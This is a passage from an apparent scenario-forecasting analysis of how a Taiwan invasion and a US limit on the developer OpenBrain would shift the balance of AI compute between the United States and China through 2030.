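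Like the permanent-loss curve, this branch assumes that packaging plants outside Taiwan quickly take over. The recovery also depends on countries that the war would hurt badly. Insurance Journal (2026) gives estimated first-year losses of 23% of GDP in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union. If fighting or a financial crisis stopped South Korea's memory makers or ASML, the recovery in this branch would have to be slower.

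China gains less than in the original story. When the invasion begins, the United States has about 119 million H100e and China about 6 million. If the United States gets no new chips for two years, Chinese output doubles annually and both countries lose a tenth of their chips each year, the United States would have 96 million and China 11 million by July 2030. The American lead would fall from about twentyfold to almost ninefold.

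The American president's limit on OpenBrain could matter more than the invasion in deciding which single developer leads. A Chinese developer given all 11 million of China's H100e would have more compute than OpenBrain only if OpenBrain had less than about 12% of the American stock. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 14% of the American stock at the end of 2025, so even a fairly mild limit could put the Chinese developer ahead. A writer should therefore make the limit a separate branch, with its own date and probability, because the limit and a war could each happen without the other.
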